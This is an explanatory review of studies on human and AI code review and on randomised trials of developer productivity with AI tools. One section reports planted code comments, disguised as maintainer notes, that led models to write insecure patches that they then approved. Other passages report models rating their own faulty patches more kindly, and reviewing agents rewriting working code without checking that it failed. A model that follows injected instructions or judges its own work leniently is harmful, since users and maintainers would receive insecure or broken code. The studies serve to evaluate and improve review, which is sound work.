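A specific task seems to help reviewers more than a list of reminders. Basili and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which some reviewers followed a procedure for finding one class of defect, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types. These reviewers found about 35% more defects than those who used a general checklist or no method, and they were no worse at noticing defects outside their class. Reviewers with the checklist did no better than those with no method.

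### Starting from an automated review

AI tools can now give reviewers a list of possible problems before they have read any code. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output or advice with less checking than it needs. Spinellis describes two kinds of resulting error in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. A person makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong suggestion, such as a routine that duplicates an existing one, and an error of omission by overlooking a problem the system did not address, such as a missing test.

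Spinellis gives reasons to expect both in code review. Programmers who don't understand a system usually fail to get a change working, but a reviewer can approve a change without understanding it. AI-written code also tends to look right even when it is wrong. The argument draws on psychology and on studies of automation in other fields, so it needs testing on people who review code.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran such a test with 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals, who had 11 years of programming experience on average. They reviewed small Java and Python programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, into which the researchers had planted 48 issues. These ranged from duplicated code to faulty logic. The analysis covers 72 reviews, divided equally among three conditions:

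- the reviewer started with nothing but the program;
- the reviewer started with a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments;
- the reviewer started with a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers had written but presented as automated.

Starting from ChatGPT's review did not help people find more of the planted issues. The median reviewer reported half of them, the same as without help. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% on average, so the reviewers added very little. If they had also found half of the issues ChatGPT missed, matching the unaided rate, they would have reported about 71%.

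They did report more issues in total, 11.8 per review compared with 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3 and gave the planted issues an average of 2.2 and the additional issues from ChatGPT an average of 1.6. One of these additional issues was a suggestion to add comments to code that was already clear. ChatGPT also missed a serious bug in which a program converted numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for hexadecimal (base 16).

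The automated review did not save time either. Reviews took 42 minutes on average without help, 56 minutes with ChatGPT's review and 57 with the complete one. These differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as faulty, so the experiment does not establish that automated reviews slow people down. Automated reviews may fail to save time because a reviewer has to read each comment and check it against the code. The automated reviews had no clear effect on how confident reviewers were in their work.

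Tufano and colleagues also conclude that reviewers kept mostly to the places that the automated review had flagged. Unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review and 407 for those who started from the complete one. The researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. Individual reviewers commented on about as many lines in each condition, so those who started from the same automated review tended to comment on the same lines. This matters for teams because two colleagues who both begin with the same automated review may miss more of the same errors than two who begin with the code.

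Reviewers found few of the issues that ChatGPT had missed, which is consistent with an error of omission but doesn't prove one. Those issues may also have been harder for people to find, in which case reviewers would have found fewer than half of them however carefully they looked.

The evidence on errors of commission is even weaker. Reviewers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, but nobody checked how many of those were wrong. In the third condition, they kept nearly everything, which was correct because every issue was real. To test for errors of commission, researchers would have to plant false comments and count how often reviewers removed them.

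GPT-4 is far behind current models, and a modern tool would probably flag more of the planted issues. In the third condition, which imitates a much better tool, reviewers typically reported every planted issue. That condition cannot show how people behave when a very good tool misses something important, because the tool's list included every planted issue. The programs were also small and unfamiliar, and 24 reviews in each condition may have been too few to detect moderate effects.

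*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), a later comparison of ChatGPT's reviews with human ones, cites the experiment as evidence that starting from an AI review is counterproductive. That overstates the result, since reviewers with ChatGPT's help found as many planted issues as those without it. The result is still disappointing, because the help didn't lead reviewers to find more of them.

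Tufano and colleagues recommend that people inspect the code before seeing the automated review, though their experiment did not test that order. Inspecting the code first would keep the person's search independent of the tool's, but it would not save time.

Factors other than AI comments also influence where reviewers look. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find a bug if its file came earlier in the list. In another experiment, by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, seeing earlier reviewers' comments helped people find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have missed. A smaller experiment by Hanam and colleagues gave 11 people a tool that traces which other code a change affects but leaves the reviewer to judge whether anything is wrong. They worked faster and found more bugs with it.

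### Code that carries an AI label

Reviewers might also check code less carefully because they believe a machine wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested how that belief affects reading. They recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Some sections carried a label saying that an AI tool had generated them, along with the supposed prompt. Other participants saw the same sections without the label.

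People had written all of the code. The researchers took it from pre-ChatGPT versions of two open-source projects and invented the tool named on the label. Any difference in reading therefore came from the label, not from the way AI models write code.

Participants spent longer looking at the labelled code. On a fairly complex section of 25 lines, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. On a dense six-line section it added about five seconds, or a third, and on the simplest sections it made almost no difference. The estimates for individual sections are imprecise because people read at very different speeds, but the overall effect was clear.

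Khojah and colleagues also measured how far people's eyes jumped between resting points, since longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading. The label did not change the length of the jumps. They conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly, although many said in interviews that they had been more careful.

That conclusion depends on how well the length of a jump measures thoroughness. Someone who reads a difficult passage twice looks at it for longer without making shorter jumps, and may notice the error on the second reading. Khojah and colleagues cite a study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked at buggy code for longer tended to find more bugs.

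The experiment cannot show whether the extra time helped, because the researchers did not score whether participants found the faults planted in the files. The faults were there to make the task realistic, and the researchers told participants that nobody would assess their performance.

The label also combined the disclosure that an AI had written the code with the prompt used to generate it. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that the code met it. Seven read it first as documentation, to understand what the code was for, and two did both. Some of the extra time may therefore have gone into comparing the code with the prompt rather than looking harder at code they distrusted. One participant used the comparison to ask whether the author had intended what the tool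 produced.

Expectations about AI affected what people looked for. Twenty of the 32 said they applied the same criteria to all the code, and the other 12 said they varied them. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. If either group is wrong about where AI models tend to fail, it will look hardest for the problems that are least likely to be there. People's accounts also didn't reliably match what they did. One test manager said that AI-labelled code needed little attention unless there was time to spare, but spent longer on it than on the rest.

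The experiment showed no sign that people check code less because an AI wrote it, and in this setting the label drew attention. However, it provides little evidence about automation bias in daily work, because the participants had never used the fictional tool. A developer who has approved hundreds of good changes from a familiar agent may respond differently to the label.

Reviewers' attention can also change without their decisions changing. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed fixes to a Java charting library that carried arbitrary labels for priority and for the author's seniority. Participants put more visual effort into fixes labelled high-priority and rated their quality higher, but were no more likely to accept them. The seniority label changed where participants looked but not how well they performed. An earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram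 and colleagues, which Khojah and colleagues cite, found that reviewers moved their attention from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the fix. That would be risky if a coding agent had written both the fix and the tests.

### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

None of these experiments used real AI-written changes to a project that the reviewers knew well. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes closer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real issues from open-source projects and automated tests check each fix. It asked four active maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, to review 296 changes that five AI models from 2024 and 2025 had written for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest.

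The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the same projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

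They gave three main reasons. Some changes failed to fix the issue or contained bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The benchmark's tests missed those bugs and breakages and do not measure code quality. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, was in code quality.

Maintainers' verdicts vary considerably even when the code is acceptable. They accepted only 68% of the fixes that their own projects had once merged, although they judged the average one to be 90% of the way to being ready. Standards may have changed since, and the maintainers could not run the project's usual automated checks, but some of the rejections must still reflect one reviewer's preferences. Preference does not explain the whole gap between tests and maintainers, though. When METR counted a change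 as a success if the maintainer thought it more than 80% of the way to being ready, the AI models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

This result also bears on automation bias. The maintainers knew that the changes had passed automated tests, and they still rejected at least half of the AI-written ones. They evidently did not treat the tests as a substitute for their own judgement. METR had no comparison group that lacked this information, so the study can't show whether knowing about the tests made the maintainers more lenient. No one planted known errors in the changes either, so the study can't measure how often maintainers fail to notice errors.

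The exact proportion is out of date, since current models are much stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human author would normally revise a change after the first comments. METR expects that better prompting or feedback would fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI models. The changes were also small, with the human fixes for these issues averaging about 17 lines, far less than many agents now submit at once.

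Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests taken from pull requests may be too strict, because their authors wrote them to confirm one particular change rather than accept every valid solution. This seems to have been uncommon in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

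## Experiments on AI reviewers with different context or a different model

An AI reviewer can share more with the author of a change than any human colleague does. It may be the same model, working in the same conversation, with every assumption behind the code still in view. Developers can separate the two in several ways:

- start a new session, so that the reviewer has not seen the conversation in which the author produced the work (fresh-context review);
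- withhold the author's reasoning, such as its explanations and the approaches it dropped;
- withhold the requirements, so that the reviewer sees only the finished work;
- use a different model (cross-model review).

An AI reviewer in a new session normally can't see the author's reasoning, and a review by a different model usually starts in a new session. Many experiments therefore change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

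### Rating a patch in the conversation that produced it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges the same patch more kindly when the conversation implies that the model wrote it. They used ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. In the main coding test, models wrote patches for real issues from open-source projects and rated how correct the patches were. There were three conditions:

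- same turn, in which the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response;
- previous turn, in which the patch appeared as the model's own earlier message and the user then asked for a rating;
- a baseline, in which the patch appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message.

Khullar and colleagues ran each project's tests to find out which patches worked, then measured how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. It was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. At 0.89, the faulty patch gets the higher rating in about 11 of every 100 pairs, compared with about one in the baseline. AUROC fell mostly because ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones.

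The bias also affected approvals. The researchers planted code comments, disguised as notes from maintainers, that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that the model had written it.

Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect. In a new conversation, the average rating typically changed by less than half a point out of ten depending on whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it answered did not consistently reduce the bias.

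In the coding tests, the bias mostly disappeared and AUROC returned to 0.99 when the researchers inserted another model's patch as the reviewer's own earlier message. A team that tests its reviewer on a stored set of other authors' code could therefore overestimate how well a model will review its own code.

Moving the patch to a new conversation before asking for a rating is an easy remedy. Its benefit today is uncertain because the models tested are well behind current ones, and each test involved a single patch or action rather than the long sessions in which agents now work.

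Self-attribution bias is different from self-preference, which is a tendency to choose one's own work over someone else's. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku picked its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also picked Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the remaining gap came from a preference for documented code. When only one solution had documentation, Claude chose it in 84% of cases. No model significantly preferred its own code once the researchers standardised the style. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports a similar result for four models that revised their own drafts against instructions a program could check. Avoiding self-preference is therefore a weak reason to use a different model as the reviewer, since that model may favour the same style.

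### A new session with the same model

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared review in a fresh session with self-review on 30 short works in Korean. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each, 150 in all. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days. The same model reviewed every work three times under each of four conditions.

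The main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported problems that match planted errors) and recall (the share of planted errors that the review found). It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a reviewer cannot score well by flagging everything or by reporting only one certain error. For example, if the work contains five planted errors and a review reports four problems, two of which match planted errors, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%. Song calculated F1 for each review and averaged the results.

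| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | What the model could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Second self-review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New session with the request | The request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh-context review | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

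Fresh-context review did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single self-review. Song concludes that anyone who wants a second review should get it in a fresh session. This seems reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the significance test suggests.

The prompt may have lowered the model's score on the second self-review. According to the follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help*, the script for that review asked the model to focus on parts it had not pointed out before, so it may have left out errors it had already reported. The reviews were also in different languages, English in the fresh sessions and Korean in the original session, and the program that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords.

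The results also varied from run to run. Fresh-context review scored 37.2% in its first run but 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two, and in the third run it was level with the second self-review. Song excluded one run of the single self-review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been genuine model output. That run scored 19.4%, and including it would have made fresh-context review look significantly better than self-review, as the first version of the paper claimed.

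The design also leaves out much of what a fresh session should help with. The model planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation contained no mistaken reasoning behind them. When an agent misreads a requirement, by contrast, its conversation still contains the misreading. The test-writing experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues came closer to that situation, and a fresh session did detect more faults there.

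### Adding a different model

The follow-up used the same 30 works and added three reviewers from other companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. On its own, a cross-model review was not clearly better than a fresh-context one. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 32.3%, but the difference from Claude's 28.6% was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% when it had the request, below Claude's single self-review. For code alone, Claude's fresh-context review scored highest, at 40.7% against GPT-5.4's 37.2%. On tutorials, all the cross-model reviews beat all of Claude's. Song did not test these differences by type of work.

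Different models were more useful in combination. The table shows how many planted errors at least one of two reviews found, using the first run of each.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude's self-review and second self-review | 53 of 150 (35.3%) |
| Two fresh-context reviews by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude's self-review and a GPT-5.4 review | 77 of 150 (51.3%) |
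| Claude's fresh-context review and a GPT-5.4 review | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two GPT-5.4 reviews | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

Replacing one of Claude's two fresh-context reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised the share of errors found by 14 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. But GPT-5.4 also found more errors than Claude when each worked alone. On the 29 works for which both GPT-5.4 reviews succeeded, the mixed pair found only 4 percentage points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, which was not a significant difference. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using a more capable one.

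Claude and GPT-5.4 still tended to miss the same errors. The share of errors missed by both was 43%, compared with the 36% expected if their misses had been independent. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 percentage points.

A different model also has different knowledge gaps. About 9% of the false alarms in cross-model reviews seemed to come from such gaps, according to a keyword search whose results nobody checked by hand. In most of these cases, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature associated with the author model did not exist.

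Both papers are small preprints by a single author, and both rely on the same planted errors and automated matching. The 56.7% is the highest result for mixed pairs, and pairs from other runs found as few as 44.7%. The papers are better evidence that a second reviewer should differ from the first than of how much that helps.

### How a reviewer can break working code

The experiments so far scored reviewers on what they reported. In practice, an AI reviewer often edits the code too, and its edits can introduce a regression, breaking something that used to work. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured both fixes and regressions on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 wrote a draft program. Then one of the two models received the problem and the draft in a new prompt and returned a final program, without being able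 to run anything. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether the draft and the final program were correct.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
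| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's drafts worse. Some of the improvement may have had little to do with programming skill. In one fix that Xiang and colleagues describe, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing program from reading the answer.

Whether review helps depends on how good the drafts already are. Let *p* be the share of drafts that work, *f* the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer fixes, and *b* the share of working drafts that it breaks. Review changes the share of correct programs by

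(1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*

Only ten of Claude's 116 drafts were faulty. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of the others, so its review would have done net harm even if it had fixed all ten. A reviewer that fixed three of the ten, as both models did, would need to break fewer than 3% of the working drafts to be worth using. GPT-5.5's drafts were weaker, so a reviewer as good at fixing them as Claude could have broken up to 31% of the working ones before doing more harm than good. As drafts improve, reviewers that edit code therefore have to break a much smaller share of the working ones.

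Xiang and colleagues read some of the broken programs to see what went wrong. In one, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's correct method of tracking a moving median with a different data structure, and the new version failed. In another, GPT-5.5 revised its own draft and deleted a check that looked unnecessary but was needed in a rare case. Successful fixes tended to repair one local fault and leave the rest of the design unchanged. This pattern is an impression from selected examples, and the researchers did not count how often each reviewer rewrote a program.

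The experiment's prompt may have encouraged rewriting, because the reviewer always had to output a complete program and had no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changing. The experiment also used only two models, one stronger than the other, so it is better evidence for using a stronger reviewer than for combining models from different companies. Stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since replaced both, so teams can no longer use this ranking to choose a model.

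A reviewer may edit working code because the request implies that something is wrong with it. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents told to review a pull request and fix any problems nearly always changed something, even when the pull request had no defect. Agents that instead received the results of an automated checker that had found nothing made no changes. The two groups also had different instructions, so the checker may not fully explain the difference.

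*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models rejected correct programs more often when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. The average rejection rate across five older models rose from 42% to 61%. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six current models and found that errors in the benchmark had exaggerated the problem. One set of tests never ran, and 79 programs that still counted as correct after a first check had defects. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

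Farrag then ran the proposed fixes. When a reviewer correctly rejected a faulty program, its fix passed the tests 93% of the time. When it rejected a program that still counted as correct after the relabelling, 29% of the fixes failed the tests or did not run. A team that applied every fix automatically would therefore break about 1.7% of its correct programs (29% of the 5.9% that were wrongly rejected). In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, reviewers broke between 3% and 12% of working drafts. Farrag's prompt asked for a verdict before any fix, which may explain the lower rate, but the models and tasks also differed.

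A reviewer that can run code may still reject correct programs. Farrag also tested a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra, which accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 18% of those labelled correct. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In all but three of these, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that, without confirming that the original failed.

A reviewer that correctly detects a failure can still cause regressions if its feedback does not identify what is wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents told only that verification had failed repaired a third to a half of their mistakes, but the same round of repairs raised the regression rate by 3 to 9 percentage points.

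### Reviewing changes to a whole repository

Unlike a contest problem or a short function, a change to a large project may be wrong because of code in another file. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested reviewers on 90 agent-written patches for Django, a large Python framework for building websites. The reviewers were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. They worked in new sessions with the issue text and the full repository, and could write and run their own tests, but did not see messages from the agent that wrote the patch.

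All the patches had passed the original benchmark's tests. The researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stricter tests and a later check of every label. Every reviewer accepted many of the wrong patches, from 45% for Opus at high effort to 78% for Haiku at low effort. Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at any setting, so its main weakness was accepting wrong ones.

In Farrag's experiment, by contrast, reviewers accepted only about 1% of faulty programs. The models were of the same generation, but Farrag's programs were short and most had planted bugs, while these were real mistakes in a large codebase that had already passed one set of tests. Results from short functions are therefore a poor guide to how much a reviewer will miss in a real project.

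Some of the accepted patches may not have been wrong, though. Another model judged whether the issue required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Of the 55 patches counted as wrong, it found that the issue clearly required this behaviour for only six and did not require it for 32. Opus at medium effort accepted one of the six and 17 of the 32. Two of the three authors work for a company whose tool reviews changes in this way, although the results are not very favourable to it.

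The reviewers' catches overlapped heavily. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, with 22 patches rejected by both. Both missed 21, compared with about 13 expected if their misses were independent. Differences between patches explained far more of the variation in what reviewers caught than differences in model and effort did. The theory of correlated misses predicts this pattern when some errors are much harder to catch than others. However, all three reviewers came from one company, and catches by models from different companies might overlap less.

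Raising Opus's effort from low to medium cut the share of wrong patches it accepted from 67% to 47%, but raising it to high cut the share only to 45%. The smaller models gained more from the move from medium to high, and Haiku at high effort came fairly close to Opus at medium for about 8% of the cost. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tested earlier models, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 outperformed the larger Sonnet 4.6 as a reviewer. Teams should choose a reviewer by testing how well it reviews, rather than by its size or its skill at writing code.

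Of 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect in their comments, according to other models that classified the comments. A team that reads only the verdict would miss this information.

A new session also does not remove what a model learned in training. Given only the issue text, Opus could reproduce about two-thirds of the lines in Django's official fixes that were not in the issue. The reviewer accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews where such memories seemed decisive, and 46% in other reviews. It may have compared the patch with a fix it remembered instead of checking what the code did. However, those patches may also have been harder to judge, so the memories were not necessarily the cause.

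The experiment by Shen and colleagues shows how much a capable fresh-context reviewer can miss in a real codebase. Because they did not vary what the reviewer knew about the author's work, and all their reviewers came from one company, they could not test whether a reviewer with more context or a model from another company would have caught what was missed.

### Anchoring and intent

Hiding the author's conversation with the user from a reviewer prevents anchoring, in which an early assumption pulls later judgements towards it. But that conversation may be the only record of what the user wanted and why the author made certain choices. Without it, a reviewer may miss that the code does the wrong thing, or may wrongly change something the user asked for.

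Sharing the coding agent's reasoning with a reviewer is riskier than sharing the user's request. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the claims that coding agents made while they worked. About 5.5% of their claims about the task were faulty, compared with 13.5% of their claims about the existing code and 14.7% of their claims about how a fix would work. A reviewer that reads the agent's account of the code is therefore more likely to adopt a mistake than one that reads its summary of the task. Giving the reviewer the user's original request instead of that summary avoids the agent's errors about the task as well.

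Song's follow-up compared reviewers with and without the original request and found no consistent pattern. GPT-5.4's overall F1 was almost the same either way. With the request, its F1 was higher on code (37.2% compared with 29.8%) but lower on presentation scripts (15.4% compared with 25.8%). Claude in a new session did worse on code with the request (34.1% compared with 40.7%). The study did not test any of these differences for significance. It also could not measure the main drawback of hiding the request, which is that a reviewer may not notice when the author has misunderstood what the user wanted. The planted errors were factual mistakes, contradictions and omissions added to finished work, and none came from such a misunderstanding.

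In the invented billing example, a reviewer in the conversation that produced the late-fee code would see the mistaken unit stated as fact and might accept it. A reviewer in a new session, with the request and access to the rest of the code, would not start with that mistake and could find the right unit by checking how other modules use the field.

Under that arrangement, the reviewer still doesn't see decisions the user made during the conversation, such as exempting charities from the fee, and might report the exemption as a bug or remove it. Someone would have to add the decision to the written request before the review. The reviewer could also examine the change before reading the author's reasoning, though none of these experiments tested that order.

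## Randomised trials of developers with and without AI tools

How much review a team needs depends partly on how much work its developers submit and how good that work is. AI tools may change both. Comparing developers who use the tools with those who don't is a poor way to measure these effects, because keen users differ from their colleagues and use AI on the tasks that suit it. In a randomised trial, chance decides which developers, or which of their tasks, are allowed AI. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance, which statistical tests can allow for.

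### Autocomplete and early chat tools

The first trials tested autocomplete. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments on Copilot in ordinary workplaces, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on employment, describes the third company as a large manufacturer. Over two to eight months, the developers who received Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week than those who did not, and less experienced developers gained more.

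The experiments measured output in pull requests, which are easy to inflate, so the 26% increase may not all be extra finished work, though it does give colleagues more to review. The only measure of quality was how often the code built successfully, meaning that automated tools could turn it into a running program. Code that builds can still be wrong, for example by charging a customer in the wrong unit. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports that Copilot users at Accenture had a lower build success rate, but that the three experiments combined showed no difference.

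In a trial at Google by Paradis and colleagues, 96 developers worked on a realistic C++ task. Those with three AI features, including autocomplete and chat, were 21% faster on average. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for developers' skill and familiarity with the task.

Developers' opinions of the tools improved more clearly than their measured output. *Dear Diary* (Butler and Haniyur, 2024) describes a trial and a three-week diary study at a large software company. Participants came to find AI tools more useful and enjoyable, but no more trustworthy. Borg and colleagues report that 84% of participants described positive changes in their daily work, while activity records from the trial's 51 developers showed no statistically significant change. With so few developers, the trial could easily have missed a real gain.

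### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR designed its first trial to avoid two weaknesses of earlier trials: artificial tasks and output counts that AI can inflate. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects had strict standards and averaged over a million lines of code.

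Each developer listed real issues, usually two hours of work or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. Because the developers had defined the work in advance, they could not seem more productive by splitting it up or writing longer code. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, an editor with a built-in chat and agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

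Across 246 issues, access to AI increased the time per issue by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the forecasts, the issues randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, and the 19% adjusts for that. The developers reported their own times, but screen recordings gave nearly the same result for the issues that were recorded.

The interval only just excludes zero, and a second method, which allowed for chance in the choice of developers as well as issues, gave a somewhat wider interval. The trial is therefore only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but much stronger evidence that it did not speed them up as much as they expected.

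The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code. In the recorded sessions with AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

They also lost more time on familiar kinds of issues. One developer explained that the model lacked the team's knowledge of the data the code would handle, including an odd backward-compatibility case that required keeping a particular line. Such knowledge helped these developers notice the tool's mistakes, but it also let them work quickly without the tool.

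Becker and colleagues therefore expect larger gains in small new projects and unfamiliar code. Lack of practice with Cursor might also explain some of the slowdown, but the evidence is thin. The only developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of experience with it seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later reported over 100 hours, and including that person's issues reduced the apparent gain to roughly zero.

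The result is weak evidence of what AI tools can do today, since the models in the trial are nearly two years old and far weaker than current ones. The trial's evidence about how badly people judge their own speed may stay relevant for longer.

### Feeling faster

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated the reduction at 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further from the measured result. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

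The developers' forecasts correlated reasonably well with how long the issues took (about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so they could tell long jobs from short ones. But nobody did the same issue both with and without AI, so they had no direct way to see whether the tool had saved them time. They may also have judged speed by effort. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort". That can make a tool worth using even if it saves no time, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial.

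This error is a reason to be careful with surveys. In a 2026 METR survey, 349 technical workers typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The survey result concerns value rather than speed, and people may judge the effects of newer tools more accurately. But in the 2025 trial, developers' estimates of the change in their speed were off by 39 percentage points, enough that they mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

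### Why METR's follow-up could not settle the matter

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that METR began in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The design was much the same, but METR paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

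The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The change from taking 19% longer to taking 18% less time can't be attributed to better tools alone, because the developers who returned, the tasks they submitted and their pay had also changed.

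The larger problem was that some developers and tasks never entered the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty hours without it, because being randomly assigned to do them without AI would be so painful.

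An invented example shows how this selection effect can shrink the measured gain. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, cutting the total from 20 hours to 15, or by 25%. If the developer keeps four of the five faster tasks out of the trial, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, so the measured saving is only about 8%. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for those six tasks, but they no longer represent the developer's job.

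Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while waiting for an agent, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. The case that the estimates were too low is convincing, because the missing tasks and people were mostly those for which developers expected AI to help most. But the size of the underestimate is unknown. Developers' expectations had been badly wrong in the first trial, so the tasks they held back may not have been the ones where AI saved the most time.

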